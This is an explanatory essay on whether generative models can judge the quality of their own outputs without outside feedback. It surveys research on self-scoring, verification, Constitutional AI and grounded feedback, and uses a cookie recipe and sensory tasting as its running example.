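# Can generative models assess the quality of their own outputs without external feedback?

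## What it means for a model to judge its own output

A generative model is a computer system trained on many existing examples to produce new text, images, sound or code. Most such models can also evaluate what they have produced. For example, a user can ask a model to give a mark out of ten to a poem or business letter it has just written. Self-assessment is a model's judgement of the quality of its own output. Developers use it to pick the best of several drafts, to flag answers that need a second look, and as a signal for further training. Researchers disagree about how much this judgement is worth when nothing outside the model checks it, and the question is hardest to settle where people judge quality by tasting, looking or reading.

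Suppose a model writes a recipe for chocolate chip cookies and, when asked, rates it 9 out of 10 before anyone has baked it. The 9 could refer to the text of the recipe, including whether the steps are in a workable order and whether the method uses every listed ingredient. It could also refer to the cookie the recipe would produce, including its spread, crispness and sweetness, or to how much people would like that cookie. The model has only the text to go on, so to rate the cookie it must predict how the dough will bake, and to rate how much people would like it, it must also predict their tastes.

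One prompt in *What can large language models do for sustainable food?* (2025) asks a model to rate recipes from 1 to 10 according to the taste preferences of a standard American omnivore. Another gives the ingredient lists and nutrition facts of two plant-based meat products and asks which one 100 omnivores would rank higher on a named attribute in a blind tasting. The answer to the second prompt is a much more specific claim than a bare 9 out of 10, because the prompt specifies the eaters, the conditions and the attribute, so a real tasting could prove the answer wrong.

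Published work offers a close parallel to the cookie. Anderson, Verhoef and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Recipes for Creativity*, had a language model from Meta write entries for the 2024 Pillsbury Bake-Off, an American recipe contest. A scorer, either the same model or a smaller one from Meta, ranked the candidates, and the best went into the prompts for the next round. One surviving recipe tops crescent rolls with a yuzu and tomato sauce, crispy prosciutto, and whipped cream with matcha and parmesan. Repeated rounds raised the scorer's mark from 4.00 to 4.71 out of 5. Four model evaluators then marked the results for creativity and gave about 4.1 with or without the extra rounds. The two marks used different criteria, so one could rise without the other. Nobody tasted the recipes, so neither mark shows whether they are pleasant to eat. When the scorers marked human entries, they placed the contest's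 actual winner near the top, though not first.

### How a model produces a recipe and a score

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. After "cream the butter and", "sugar" would get a high probability and "gravel" a very low one. The system generates text by drawing a token at random according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026).

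Training sets those probabilities, and Jurafsky and Martin divide it into four stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word in billions of words of web text, and the training procedure corrects it after each error. Instruction tuning uses examples of requests with suitable responses. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, where a person or another model has chosen one and rejected the other. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, then trains the model on problems that have a clear right answer, such as mathematics. The model never bakes anything during training, so its information about cookies comes from what people wrote about them and which texts about them raters preferred. That may still be a lot. Jurafsky and Martin call text alone "remarkably useful", though they note that vision or interaction with the world can make models stronger.

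The model generates the score the same way it generated the recipe. When the user asks for a rating, the model computes probabilities for the next token, and "9" is one of the candidates. Many models write reasons before the number, and those reasons are also generated text.

### Four ways to get a verdict

A prompted score is the simplest form of self-judgment. A typical template, in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), tells the model it is an expert evaluator and asks for step-by-step reasoning followed by a whole number from 1 to 10. The same template can be used on another model's output or the model's own. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested how reliable such scores are, using 5,000 prompts that each had a preferred and a rejected response. Twelve models rated every response ten times. The most consistent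 models gave their most common score for a response only 70–80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40–50% of the time. Some strong models gave even the rejected responses an average between 7 and 8 out of 10. The models were rating text from other sources, so favouritism towards their own work does not explain these results. A 9 for the cookie recipe may therefore be barely higher than a poor recipe's score, and asking again might produce an 8.

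In a comparison, the model writes two recipes, such as one with browned butter and one without, and picks the better one. This avoids the crowding of scores at the top of the scale, because the model has to choose. But *TrustJudge* (2025) documents cases where the response with the lower score wins the comparison, and cycles in which a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A model could score the browned-butter recipe 8 and the plain one 9, then pick the browned-butter recipe when comparing them, so it is hard to say that the model has a single assessment of either.

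A written critique names faults, such as a cookie recipe that omits salt or leaves no time for the dough to chill. *What Is Missing* (2026) bases a rating method on this kind of critique. The same model writes an answer and then, under changed instructions, describes what the answer lacks. Readers can check whether the recipe omits salt by reading it, but they would have to bake the cookies to check a complaint that they will turn out cakey.

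The remaining form needs no stated verdict, because a developer computes it from the model's probabilities or from repeated samples. Girrbach and colleagues asked for a rating and then, instead of drawing one number, averaged all the possible numbers by their probabilities:

S = 1·p(1) + 2·p(2) + … + 10·p(10)

One method averages the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If the model puts a probability of 0.6 on 9, 0.3 on 8 and 0.1 on 7, the score is 8.5 every time. Another method asks the model whether a response is good and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. For general-purpose judges, both methods mostly matched or beat the prompted ten-point score at picking the preferred response, by up to five percentage points on average.

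Voting samples several answers to the same question and picks the most common one. If a model is asked for a baking temperature twenty times and answers 175°C seventeen times, its agreement with itself is 85%. That figure measures how concentrated the answers are, not whether they are correct, so an error that is common in cookbooks would win the vote just as easily. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it is hard to use on whole recipes, which almost never do.

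### External and grounded feedback

Researchers distinguish self-assessment from external feedback mainly by where the information comes from. External feedback is information about an output that does not come from the model that made it. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) studies a setting without such feedback, in which one model generates, critiques and revises with no tools, answer labels or human comments. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) classes outside knowledge sources, tools and evaluation metrics as external. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, likewise separate signals such as confidence and consistency from feedback by tools, environments and users.

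Grounded feedback is external feedback that depends on what happened when someone used the output. The idea comes from the essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), which contrasts rewards that arise from consequences with human "prejudgement". In its example, a user who reports whether a cake was tasty gives a grounded reward, while an expert who assesses the proposed recipe does not.

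Someone who judges a cookie recipe by reading it, without baking the cookies, gives external but ungrounded feedback. An experienced baker may predict the result well from hundreds of earlier batches, but the prediction uses no evidence from this batch. Silver and Sutton think that relying on such judgments limits a system's performance, because the system cannot discover methods whose value its raters don't recognize in advance.

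A second model is in the same position as the reader, and papers differ on whether it counts as external. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues) lists stronger models among external sources. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses "model feedback" for feedback from any critic model, including one identical to the model that wrote the output. A different model is external by the definition above, but it may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guesses. Errors were also correlated when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task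 that is closer to a matter of taste because it has no answer key.

An outside judge does not always help either. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* reports that when the judge could not see the relevant material, the system it steered followed instructions less well than a copy with no feedback, and did worse still with each further round.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), the judge lacked material that a designer could have given it. When the judge is assessing a cookie recipe that no one has baked, it lacks the cookie, and a designer has no cookie to provide.

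A web search brings in external information, although the model still decides how it applies. The resulting judgment is usually also ungrounded, but if the recipe closely copies a published one, the search may find reviews by people who baked it. In *On Recipe Memorization and Creativity in Large Language Models*, Kvapil and Fajčík (2025) annotated 20 model-written recipes by hand to distinguish ingredients and steps traceable to online sources from new combinations and nonsense. Reviews of a published recipe apply to a generated one only to the extent that it is a copy, so a search helps least with inventive recipes.

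A code test is both external and grounded, because a computer runs the program and the outcome depends on what the program did. But the test covers only the behaviour it exercises, and if the model also wrote the test, the model still determines what is checked.

Proof checkers, programs that verify each step of a formal proof by rule, give grounded feedback on whether a proof is valid, though not on whether the theorem is interesting. They are a less obvious case of grounded feedback because nothing happens in the physical world, but a formal proof exists to pass such a check, and the text is the whole product. Silver and Sutton also treat this feedback as grounded. Their example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system.

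Human ratings in the training data are the hardest case to classify. They were external feedback when people gave them, and grounded if those people had used what they rated. But the ratings were of other outputs, and by the time the model scores a new cookie recipe, they remain only as changes to its weights. The model has received no outside information about this recipe, so the 9 is self-assessment. It may still be a good prediction, for the same reason the baker's is. When self-assessment succeeds, earlier external feedback may be partly responsible.

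### Three kinds of quality

Models often check answers more reliably than they produce them, a difference called the generation-verification gap. Because of this gap, filtering a model's outputs by a judge's scores can raise their average quality. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) argue that work on the gap has mixed up computational, factual and aesthetic cases, which differ in how cleanly researchers can measure the outcome and how easily they can trace the ability to particular training data.

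Computational quality covers whatever a calculation or a rule can settle, such as whether the quantities in a recipe are doubled correctly for a double batch, or whether a Bake-Off entry contains exactly one official Pillsbury ingredient, as the contest recipes in Anderson and colleagues' experiment had to. A short program could check either one, and so can a model that works carefully through the text, because the text contains all the information it needs.

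Factual quality concerns claims about the world, such as a note in the recipe that baking soda needs an acid to react with. People can settle such claims by consulting reference works. Davidson and colleagues regard facts as the cleanest case to study because researchers can measure both recall and recognition objectively and connect them to specific training examples. A model can judge a factual claim correctly if its training covered the subject well enough, but no one can tell from the recipe whether it did.

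Aesthetic quality can't be measured objectively. Davidson and colleagues point to people who recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to explain it, let alone match it. Sensory quality, which people taste, smell or feel, adds a further difficulty. A model can read the whole of a poem it has written, but it has to judge its own cookie recipe without tasting the cookie. People also differ in which poems and cookies they like. Food companies handle both problems with sensory panels, groups who taste products under controlled conditions and rate them.

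A single score can combine all these kinds of quality. The cookie recipe might get its 9 for correct arithmetic and chemistry and still make a dull cookie. Results for one kind of quality also may not transfer to another. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), which compared model and human revision, found that on objective tasks, models revising their work were effectively generating a new answer, with no clear gain or loss. On subjective tasks, revision failed differently, by flattening the distribution of answers.

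In *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026) infer that a trained model already has a usable sense of how good its outputs are. They found that a small model could predict, well above chance and before any special training, the scores that another model would give its answers. Silver and Sutton take the opposing view that a system without grounding in the real world, however sophisticated, becomes an "echo chamber" of what people already know.

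## The case that a model can judge its own work

People often recognise good work that they could not produce. A diner can tell a crisp pie crust from a soggy one without knowing how to make pastry. The case for self-assessment applies this idea to generative models and adds a claim about what they learn in training:

1. Recognising good work is easier than producing it.
2. Training on human text has already taught the model a great deal about what people value.
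3. So a model's judgement of its draft holds information that the model did not use in writing the draft, and choosing or revising drafts by that judgement will improve them.

The alignment researcher Jan Leike stated the first premise in its broadest form in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), calling it "a very general principle that holds across many domains". In a later interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he made the narrower claim that it is true of "a lot of tasks that we care about".

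The argument depends on the fact that models write one token at a time. If a model lists melted butter in a cookie recipe and later writes "cream the butter and sugar", it can no longer change the ingredient list. When the same model judges the recipe, it can read the whole text and catch the conflict. A request to judge may also draw on different parts of the training text, such as comments from home bakers complaining that a similar dough spread too much. Neither requires the model to learn anything new about cookies.

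### Evidence that judging is easier

In an early test at the AI company Anthropic, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave trivia questions, arithmetic, maths word problems and coding tasks to models with between 800 million and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Each model then read one of its own answers and chose between "True" and "False", and the researchers took the probability of "True" as its confidence. Their paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, reports that the largest model's answers with a confidence above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall. This advantage grew with model size, which suggests that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them.

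The models' ability to judge their own answers had limits. Without worked examples in the prompt, the confidence values were close to 50% and were a poor guide to how often the model was right. Models of every size were also better at sorting a smaller model's answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. Every task had a correct answer, so the results cover only computational and factual quality.

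Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Self-Improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation*, directly compared judging an output with producing one. They gave FLAN-T5, a family of Google models, sets of everyday words, such as "dog", "frisbee", "catch" and "throw", and asked for a sentence using all of them. People decided whether each sentence used them all correctly and coherently. The same model then answered yes or no when asked whether its sentence had used all the words correctly. The last column of the table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the score a judge would get by always answering "no" if the human verdicts were the answer key.

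| Model size (parameters) | Sentences people accepted | Correct yes/no verdicts by the model | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 27% | 42% | 73% |
| 3 billion | 39% | 54% | 61% |
| 11 billion | 60% | 66% | 40% |

Models of every size scored higher at judging than at writing, and Pang and colleagues conclude that judging is simpler. But the two percentages are hard to compare, because random guessing gets half of all yes/no questions right, while a sentence can go wrong in many ways. The smallest model judged less accurately than random guessing would. People rejected 73% of its sentences, so it would have done much better by rejecting all of them. Only the largest model did better than it would have by always answering "yes" or always answering "no". It scored 66%, compared with 60% for always answering "yes". Pang and colleagues call the experiment a preliminary demonstration.

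Better evidence comes from having a model act on its verdicts about its own answers. On twelve reasoning tasks, a model answered each question, judged its answer, and tried again if it had judged the answer wrong. Accuracy rose on eight tasks, by up to 6.5 percentage points, and fell on three. Retrying answers at random would not be expected to raise accuracy, so the verdicts seem to have contained some information about which answers were wrong.

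Reinforcement Learning Contemplation, the method in the paper's title, uses these verdicts as a training signal. The model answers questions without an answer key. A frozen copy of the original model marks each answer as correct or incorrect, or scores it from 1 to 10, and reinforcement learning makes answers with high marks more likely. With the 780-million-parameter model, average accuracy on the twelve tasks rose from 31.2% to 37.1%. Training on the true answers raised it to 43.9%, so training on the model's own verdicts achieved a little under half of that gain. Voting among 40 answers from the original model already reached 35.5%.

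*Language Model Self-improvement by Reinforcement Learning Contemplation without External Supervision* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026), an extended version, reports gains of about 15% on school maths problems and 14% on coding with newer models of 3 billion parameters. The gain was two percentage points on the sentence-writing task, which is the closest to creative work. The paper also responds to critics who find that models fail to correct themselves. It argues that these failures often come from asking the model for a free-form critique, which can be as hard to write as the original answer, while a yes or a number is easier to give.

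### Evidence that training teaches what people value

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, offer a theoretical version of the second premise. They prove, under certain assumptions, that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward function, a rule that scores each choice. The proof draws on inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from an expert's behaviour to the goals that would explain it. Here the experts are the people who wrote the training text, and each token is one of their choices. In its simplest form, the reward for adding token a to the text s is

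r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′)

where Q is the model's raw score for the token before the system converts scores to probabilities, s′ is the text with the token added, and V(s′) combines the raw scores of all the tokens that could come next. Adding up the rewards over a whole response cancels most of the terms. What remains is the logarithm of the response's probability, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. So of two cookie recipes for the same request, this reward favours the one that the model was more likely to write.

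A likely recipe is a good recipe only if the people who wrote the training text were good at what they were doing. The proof assumes they were, and the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists among its assumptions that the training data consists of near-optimal expert demonstrations. The web is full of mediocre cookie recipes, so an ordinary one could easily outscore an excellent but unusual one under this reward. Asking the model for a rating might work better, because it can then draw on what people wrote about recipes as well as the recipes themselves.

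Zhang and colleagues tested how much a model can do when asked. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters that had not yet gone through training to follow instructions. It answered open-ended requests and then predicted the scores, from 0 to 9, that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would give each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers measured the match with a formula that gives 1 for perfect prediction and penalises large errors heavily:

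calibration = (1 − average error ÷ 9)²

Before any special training, the model scored 0.63 on HelpSteer2, a standard set of requests, which corresponds to an average error of just under two points. It scored between 0.50 and 0.70 on three other sets.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the model with Self-Evaluation Elicitation, which alternates two phases. In the first, the model earns a reward for better answers and more accurate predictions. In the second, it trains on GPT-5.4's actual scores, and this training adjusts only the predictions. After fifteen rounds, calibration was 0.73 on HelpSteer2, an average error of about 1.3 points, and between 0.61 and 0.75 on the other sets.

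The improvement was clearest where the model had been overconfident. Before training, it misdescribed the AK-47 as a bullpup, a rifle with its magazine behind the trigger, and predicted that its answer would score 8 for both helpfulness and correctness. GPT-5.4 gave the answer 2 and 1. After training, the model wrote a mediocre answer about a flashcard program that kept crashing, predicted 5 for both, and received 5 and 4.

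Zhang and colleagues conclude that the ability was mostly present before training and only needed to be brought out, since 160 different prompts were enough. But the model went through those prompts many times and wrote eight answers to each prompt on every pass. GPT-5.4 therefore scored up to 19,200 answers, which gave the model a lot of outside information. The result from before training does not have this problem, but the researchers compare it with random guessing, which a model could also beat by always guessing the judge's usual score.

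More importantly for questions of taste, the target throughout was another model's score, not human opinion. The trained model also got better at matching two judges not used in its training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so it had learned more than GPT-5.4's particular scoring patterns. But those judges are also language models, and models tend to make the same mistakes. The experiment supports the claim that a model can predict how models will rate its work, but it didn't test whether people would agree with those ratings.

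### Constitutional AI

Anthropic had put self-assessment to practical use well before these experiments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without having people label them. They wrote 16 short principles and had the model apply them.

Bai and colleagues start with a model trained on people's ratings only to be helpful, so it will assist with almost anything. In the paper's example, a user asks for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. They then prompt the model to identify what is harmful in its response, and it answers that breaking in would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal. When they prompt it to rewrite the response, it produces a refusal that gives those reasons. They repeat the critique and revision four times, drawing a principle at random each time. They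 did this for 182,831 prompts, then trained a fresh model on the revised responses, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.

In the second stage, the new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a feedback model chooses between them. One principle for choosing is to pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The principle doesn't explain what that would be, so the feedback model has to rely on what it learned in training, as the second premise holds. Its choices and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness are used to train a preference model to predict which answer a rater would choose. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to score well with the preference model.

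Only the first stage is strictly self-assessment, because the feedback model in the second was typically a related model that had only been pretrained. No person labelled any answer as harmful, but crowdworkers who compared the finished assistants judged this one less harmful than assistants trained on human harm labels. Because people judged the outcome, this is stronger evidence than agreement between models.

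Bai and colleagues found many of the model's critiques inaccurate or overstated, although the revisions were generally less harmful anyway. For large models, skipping the critique and asking directly for a revision worked nearly as well. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from the instruction to be less harmful, and little from the model's critique of its own answer. Too much training against the preference model also produced harsh answers and stock phrases, such as telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The preference model evidently gave such phrases high scores long after they had stopped improving the answers.

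Later systems have given models more of this work. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models that gives reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, unlike the previous list of standalone principles. Claude uses the document to generate training data for future versions, including rankings of possible responses. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a model that judges its own answers during training on tasks that no rule or test can check. The model follows written rubrics, and training improves its judging alongside its answers. DeepSeek dropped the separate reward model normally trained on human ratings and kept only a small set of human annotations. Other researchers have built whole training loops on a model's own verdicts or confidence.

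### The cost of asking people

Developers also have practical reasons to prefer a model's judgement. Training on human feedback typically takes tens of thousands of ratings, which take time and money to collect and can go out of date. Anthropic's earlier crowdworkers had chosen whichever answer was more harmless, which rewarded evasive replies. When the company later wanted refusals with explanations, its old ratings favoured the wrong behaviour. Changing a written principle for a model to apply is much quicker than collecting new ratings. Human raters also disagree with each other, and Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which strong model judges agreed with people about as often as people agreed among themselves.

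Raters may also be unable to judge work beyond their own skill. Someone who can't follow a proof can't mark it, and Bai and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models reached or passed human ability at more tasks. They thought AI supervision could help if the supervisor kept pace with the ability of the model it supervised and stayed aligned with what people wanted. Self-assessment more or less automatically keeps the two abilities in step, because the judge improves whenever the writer does, but it doesn't ensure that the judge stays aligned.

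These arguments apply unevenly to food and design. The expense of human ratings matters even more for cookies than for chatbot answers, since someone has to bake every batch before anyone can rate it. But the worry that raters lack skill mostly disappears when the question is whether people like the result, because a person who has never baked is still the authority on whether they enjoyed a cookie. Skill matters more in design, where an untrained person can say whether a chair is comfortable but may not notice that its joints will fail.

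### What the argument needs in taste and design

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks where the judge can find what it needs in the text, such as whether a sentence uses the word "frisbee". Pang and colleagues illustrate their first premise with an example that is closer to a matter of taste, a mystery story whose ending readers can't predict. They suggest that such a story is hard to write but relatively easy to recognise. Their experiments did not include any stories, and a model that has just read the ending would have to predict the reaction of someone who hasn't. They also accept that some qualities of a text may be hard for a model to evaluate, and that their method would not suit those.

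For a cookie recipe, the first premise has to hold without tasting. Leike has called it an important open question how much easier evaluation is than generation when there is no feedback from the real world, giving the example of judging code without running it. The second premise has to hold for texture, flavour and appearance, so people must have written enough about them, and accurately enough, for a model to predict how a new combination will turn out.

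An experiment like Zhang and colleagues', with people in place of GPT-5.4, could test both premises together. A model would write twenty cookie recipes and rank them. Someone would bake them all, and a sensory panel would rate the cookies without seeing the ranking. The model's order would have to match the panel's better than chance and better than a simple rule, such as preferring the most conventional recipe. The recipe it ranked first would also have to taste better than one picked from the twenty at random, since otherwise ranking the recipes would be no better than using the first draft. A test of design could work the same way, with people using the chairs or web pages a model had ranked.

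## The case that judgement needs evidence from outside the model

A sensory panel that tasted those twenty cookies would have evidence that the model lacked when it ranked the recipes. Critics of self-assessment argue that the model cannot make up for this by thinking harder, for two reasons. First, the model computes its verdict from the same weights that produced the recipe, so the verdict holds no new evidence about the world. Second, a system finds out what is good by acting and seeing what happens, and a judgement made in advance skips that step.

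### The information argument

Suppose a model invents a cookie with black garlic and passion fruit, a combination nobody has ever tried. Two worlds could have identical written records up to that day, yet people would love the cookie in one and spit it out in the other. The same training text would give the model the same weights in both worlds, so it would give the cookie the same rating, apart from chance differences in sampling. That rating would be badly wrong in one of the worlds. A written critique or a vote among several answers wouldn't help, because those would also be the same in both.

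Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, state the general rule using a theorem called the data-processing inequality:

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B)

I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. M is an unknown mechanism, in this case whatever determines how people will react to the cookie. D is the learner's observations, B is its background information, and Y is its output, such as a rating. If the learner uses only D, B and some unrelated randomness, its output can't contain more information about M than D and B together do.

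The ceiling may still be fairly high. People have written about garlic in sweet dishes and sour fruit in cookies, and a rating based on their reactions could be much better than a guess. The inequality also doesn't rule out that a model judges a draft using knowledge it didn't use to write it.

### What a model can work out for itself

A learner can also have information without being able to use it yet. Zenil and colleagues give an example that works equally well with drawers. A coin is in one of eight drawers, and each is equally likely. The drawers settle where the coin is, but a person who hasn't opened any has no idea. With n drawers, opening b of them gives, on average,

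log₂ n − ((n − b)/n) · log₂(n − b)

bits of information about where the coin is. Opening four of the eight gives 2 bits out of a possible 3. The person has learned something, although nobody has put anything new in the drawers.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, go further and argue that computation can create information. Standard information theory assumes an observer with unlimited computing power, who would see every consequence of a set of axioms at once. Real observers have limited computing power, so a new theorem gives them new knowledge even though it follows from axioms they already had. Finzi and colleagues therefore define epiplexity, which measures how much structure such an observer can learn from data. This doesn't contradict the data-processing inequality, which applies to a different measure of information.

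Another of their examples is AlphaZero, a game-playing system that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. It supports self-assessment less than it seems to, because although AlphaZero generated its own games, the rules determined who won, not its own judgement.

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are a better test, because a model can check them with no outside help. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, had models attempt the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad without web search, code or any other tools. A model wrote a proof and tried to improve it. The same model, given new instructions, then checked the proof step by step and listed errors and gaps. It revised the proof in response, and the cycle repeated until the proof passed five checks in a row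 or kept failing. The procedure solved five of the six problems with each of three leading models.

MathArena, a project that tests models on new competition problems, had already evaluated the same three models. Each model wrote 32 solutions per problem and selected the one it judged best. People then graded the selected solutions, which scored between 21% and 38%. Both methods relied on self-assessment, but the one that included detailed criticism and repair did far better than selection alone.

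Some of the improvement probably came from extra working time. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the models, could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, which Huang and Yang say is too few for a typical olympiad problem. Each further step gave it more tokens. They also didn't measure how often the checker was right. But the result is hard to explain if a model's judgement of its own proof is worthless. The problem, the proof and the rules of logic contain everything needed to decide whether the proof is valid, so the information argument fails for proofs.

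A model may still judge its own outputs less accurately than its information would allow. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) distinguishes the information a model contains from the information that shapes its judgement of its own conclusions. A model can contain information about its errors, and sometimes even use it, without that information affecting its self-assessment. The paper cites an experiment by Lindsey (2025), who inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model and then asked the model about its own state. Under the best conditions, the most capable models identified the concept in only about 20% of trials. This gap between what models contain and what they can report may partly explain why they often fail to correct their own mistakes.

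More computation helps only up to a point with the garlic and passion fruit cookie. A model can work out from baking chemistry that the fruit's acid will react with baking soda. It can't work out how hot a particular oven runs, and no known rule predicts from a list of ingredients how much someone will enjoy the result. The information argument is strongest for facts like these, which no one can determine from text.

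### The argument from consequences

Silver and Sutton want systems to learn from rewards based on results, not on an expert's approval beforehand. A health assistant's rewards could be based on a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity, and a language tutor's on the user's exam results. A system for reducing global warming could use measured carbon dioxide levels. People can also supply such rewards by reporting how tired they feel after exercise or how much their head hurts.

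Someone still has to choose what to measure, and a good heart rate isn't the same as good health. Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could combine several measurements to suit the user's goal, and that the user's satisfaction could then be used to adjust the combination. People would still judge, but after experiencing the results.

They argue from history. A system trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by saying that objects contain spirits, and one trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by running experiments, and a system that only studied their writing could not have done the same.

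In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton says that language models can predict what a person would say but not what will happen. Patel objects that you can ask a model how a user is likely to reply. Sutton answers that this isn't a real prediction, because the model won't change if the reply turns out differently. For example, a model might estimate that its cookies will spread to 8 centimetres when they actually spread to 12. Unless someone tells it the result, it will give the same estimate next time.

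That is a good reason to doubt that a model can keep improving by relying on its own judgement. It is a weaker reason to distrust any single judgement, since a prediction that never gets corrected can still be accurate. Sutton also makes an exception for mathematics, because a system can compute the consequences of its assumptions there, but "the empirical world has to be learned."

### Experts who judge a plan have the same problem

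The argument from consequences also counts against human experts, such as the baker who rates a recipe without baking it.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well experts judge plans in their own field, research on language models. Reviewers had already scored a set of research ideas, some from human experts and some from a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Si and colleagues then recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each one an idea. Each researcher spent about 100 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper. New reviewers scored the papers without knowing where each idea came from. The table gives average scores out of 10.

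| Score | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Excitement | 5.7 | 3.9 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| Overall | 5.4 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

The reviewers preferred the AI ideas on every measure, but that advantage disappeared once researchers tried the ideas. The human ideas then came out slightly ahead, though with so few projects the difference could be chance. Some of the original reviewers had admitted they were speculating. One wrote "This is pretty hard to predict" and gave a score that assumed the experiments would succeed.

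The ideas' scores before and after the experiments were almost unrelated. For overall quality, the correlation was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ideas, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. But with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones, these figures are also consistent with a true correlation of about 0.3. The later reviewers also marked the quality of the experiments, which nobody could have judged from the idea alone. All the ideas were about prompting language models. People who get faster feedback may predict better than these reviewers did. Bakers, for example, see the result of each recipe within the hour.

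### Why people may have to do the tasting

A researcher who has worked on machine learning for food since 2022 makes a similar case from practice in *The bottleneck to AI solving lab-grown meat will be taste*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Many life sciences make progress by shrinking a problem, running thousands of tiny experiments and measuring each one precisely, but the researcher argues that none of these steps works for food.

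Tiny portions of food don't feel like normal ones, because people sense texture over whole bites. Eating a slice of steak one millimetre thick is nothing like eating a steak. The author thinks machines can approximate only about three of the hundreds of ways people describe enjoying food: how tough it is to bite, how thick a liquid feels and how crisp a dry food is.

Ingredients also change each other's effects, so results for one food don't carry over to another. Fish sauce, for example, has a very different effect in a beer than in a Thai curry. The start-up Osmo has a model that predicts how a single molecule will smell, but the author doesn't expect it to work for food, which contains many molecules.

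Even a perfect chemical description of a food would leave out the person eating it. People hate a scent labelled as vomit and love the same scent labelled as parmesan. Orange dye makes cheddar taste more intense, even to trained tasters, and coffee tastes more bitter from a white mug than from a clear glass. Korean people like Korean food much more than Indian people do. The author concludes that the way forward is "getting people to eat things and fill out forms at scale."

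The post relies mostly on the author's own experience, and some of its points are better arguments against building an artificial tongue than against prediction. A language model doesn't need a tongue to know that a white mug can affect how bitter coffee tastes, because researchers have written about it. The model could take the mug into account in its predictions. The point about ingredients is harder to answer. A model may have read about each ingredient and each effect separately, but have read nothing about how they combine in a new product.

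*Can AI Predict Deliciousness*, an article from the Institute of Food Technologists, describes a project to develop a plant-based yogurt. Researchers first set targets for creaminess, tanginess, consistency and uniformity. An algorithm then proposed three recipes at a time, a sensory panel rated them, and the ratings were fed back into the algorithm. After ten rounds it was within 1% of the target, while a food scientist with the same 40 hours got within 15%. The algorithm was better than the expert at choosing what to try next, but it still needed people to taste all 30 recipes. The project also left open whether people would like a yogurt that met the target.

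### What past meals leave open

The most important reply to both arguments is that text already records many consequences. People developed the standard chocolate chip cookie recipe by baking cookies, tasting them and changing the quantities. Home bakers then reported which versions came out dry. A model trained on those recipes and reviews learns from the results of these tastings without tasting anything itself.

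Patel makes this point to Sutton with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. No one could work out by reasoning alone how to hunt a seal in the Arctic and prepare it safely. Communities learned how by trial and error over generations, and new hunters copied older ones. Sutton accepts the account, but regards such copying as a small addition to the trial and error that people share with other animals.

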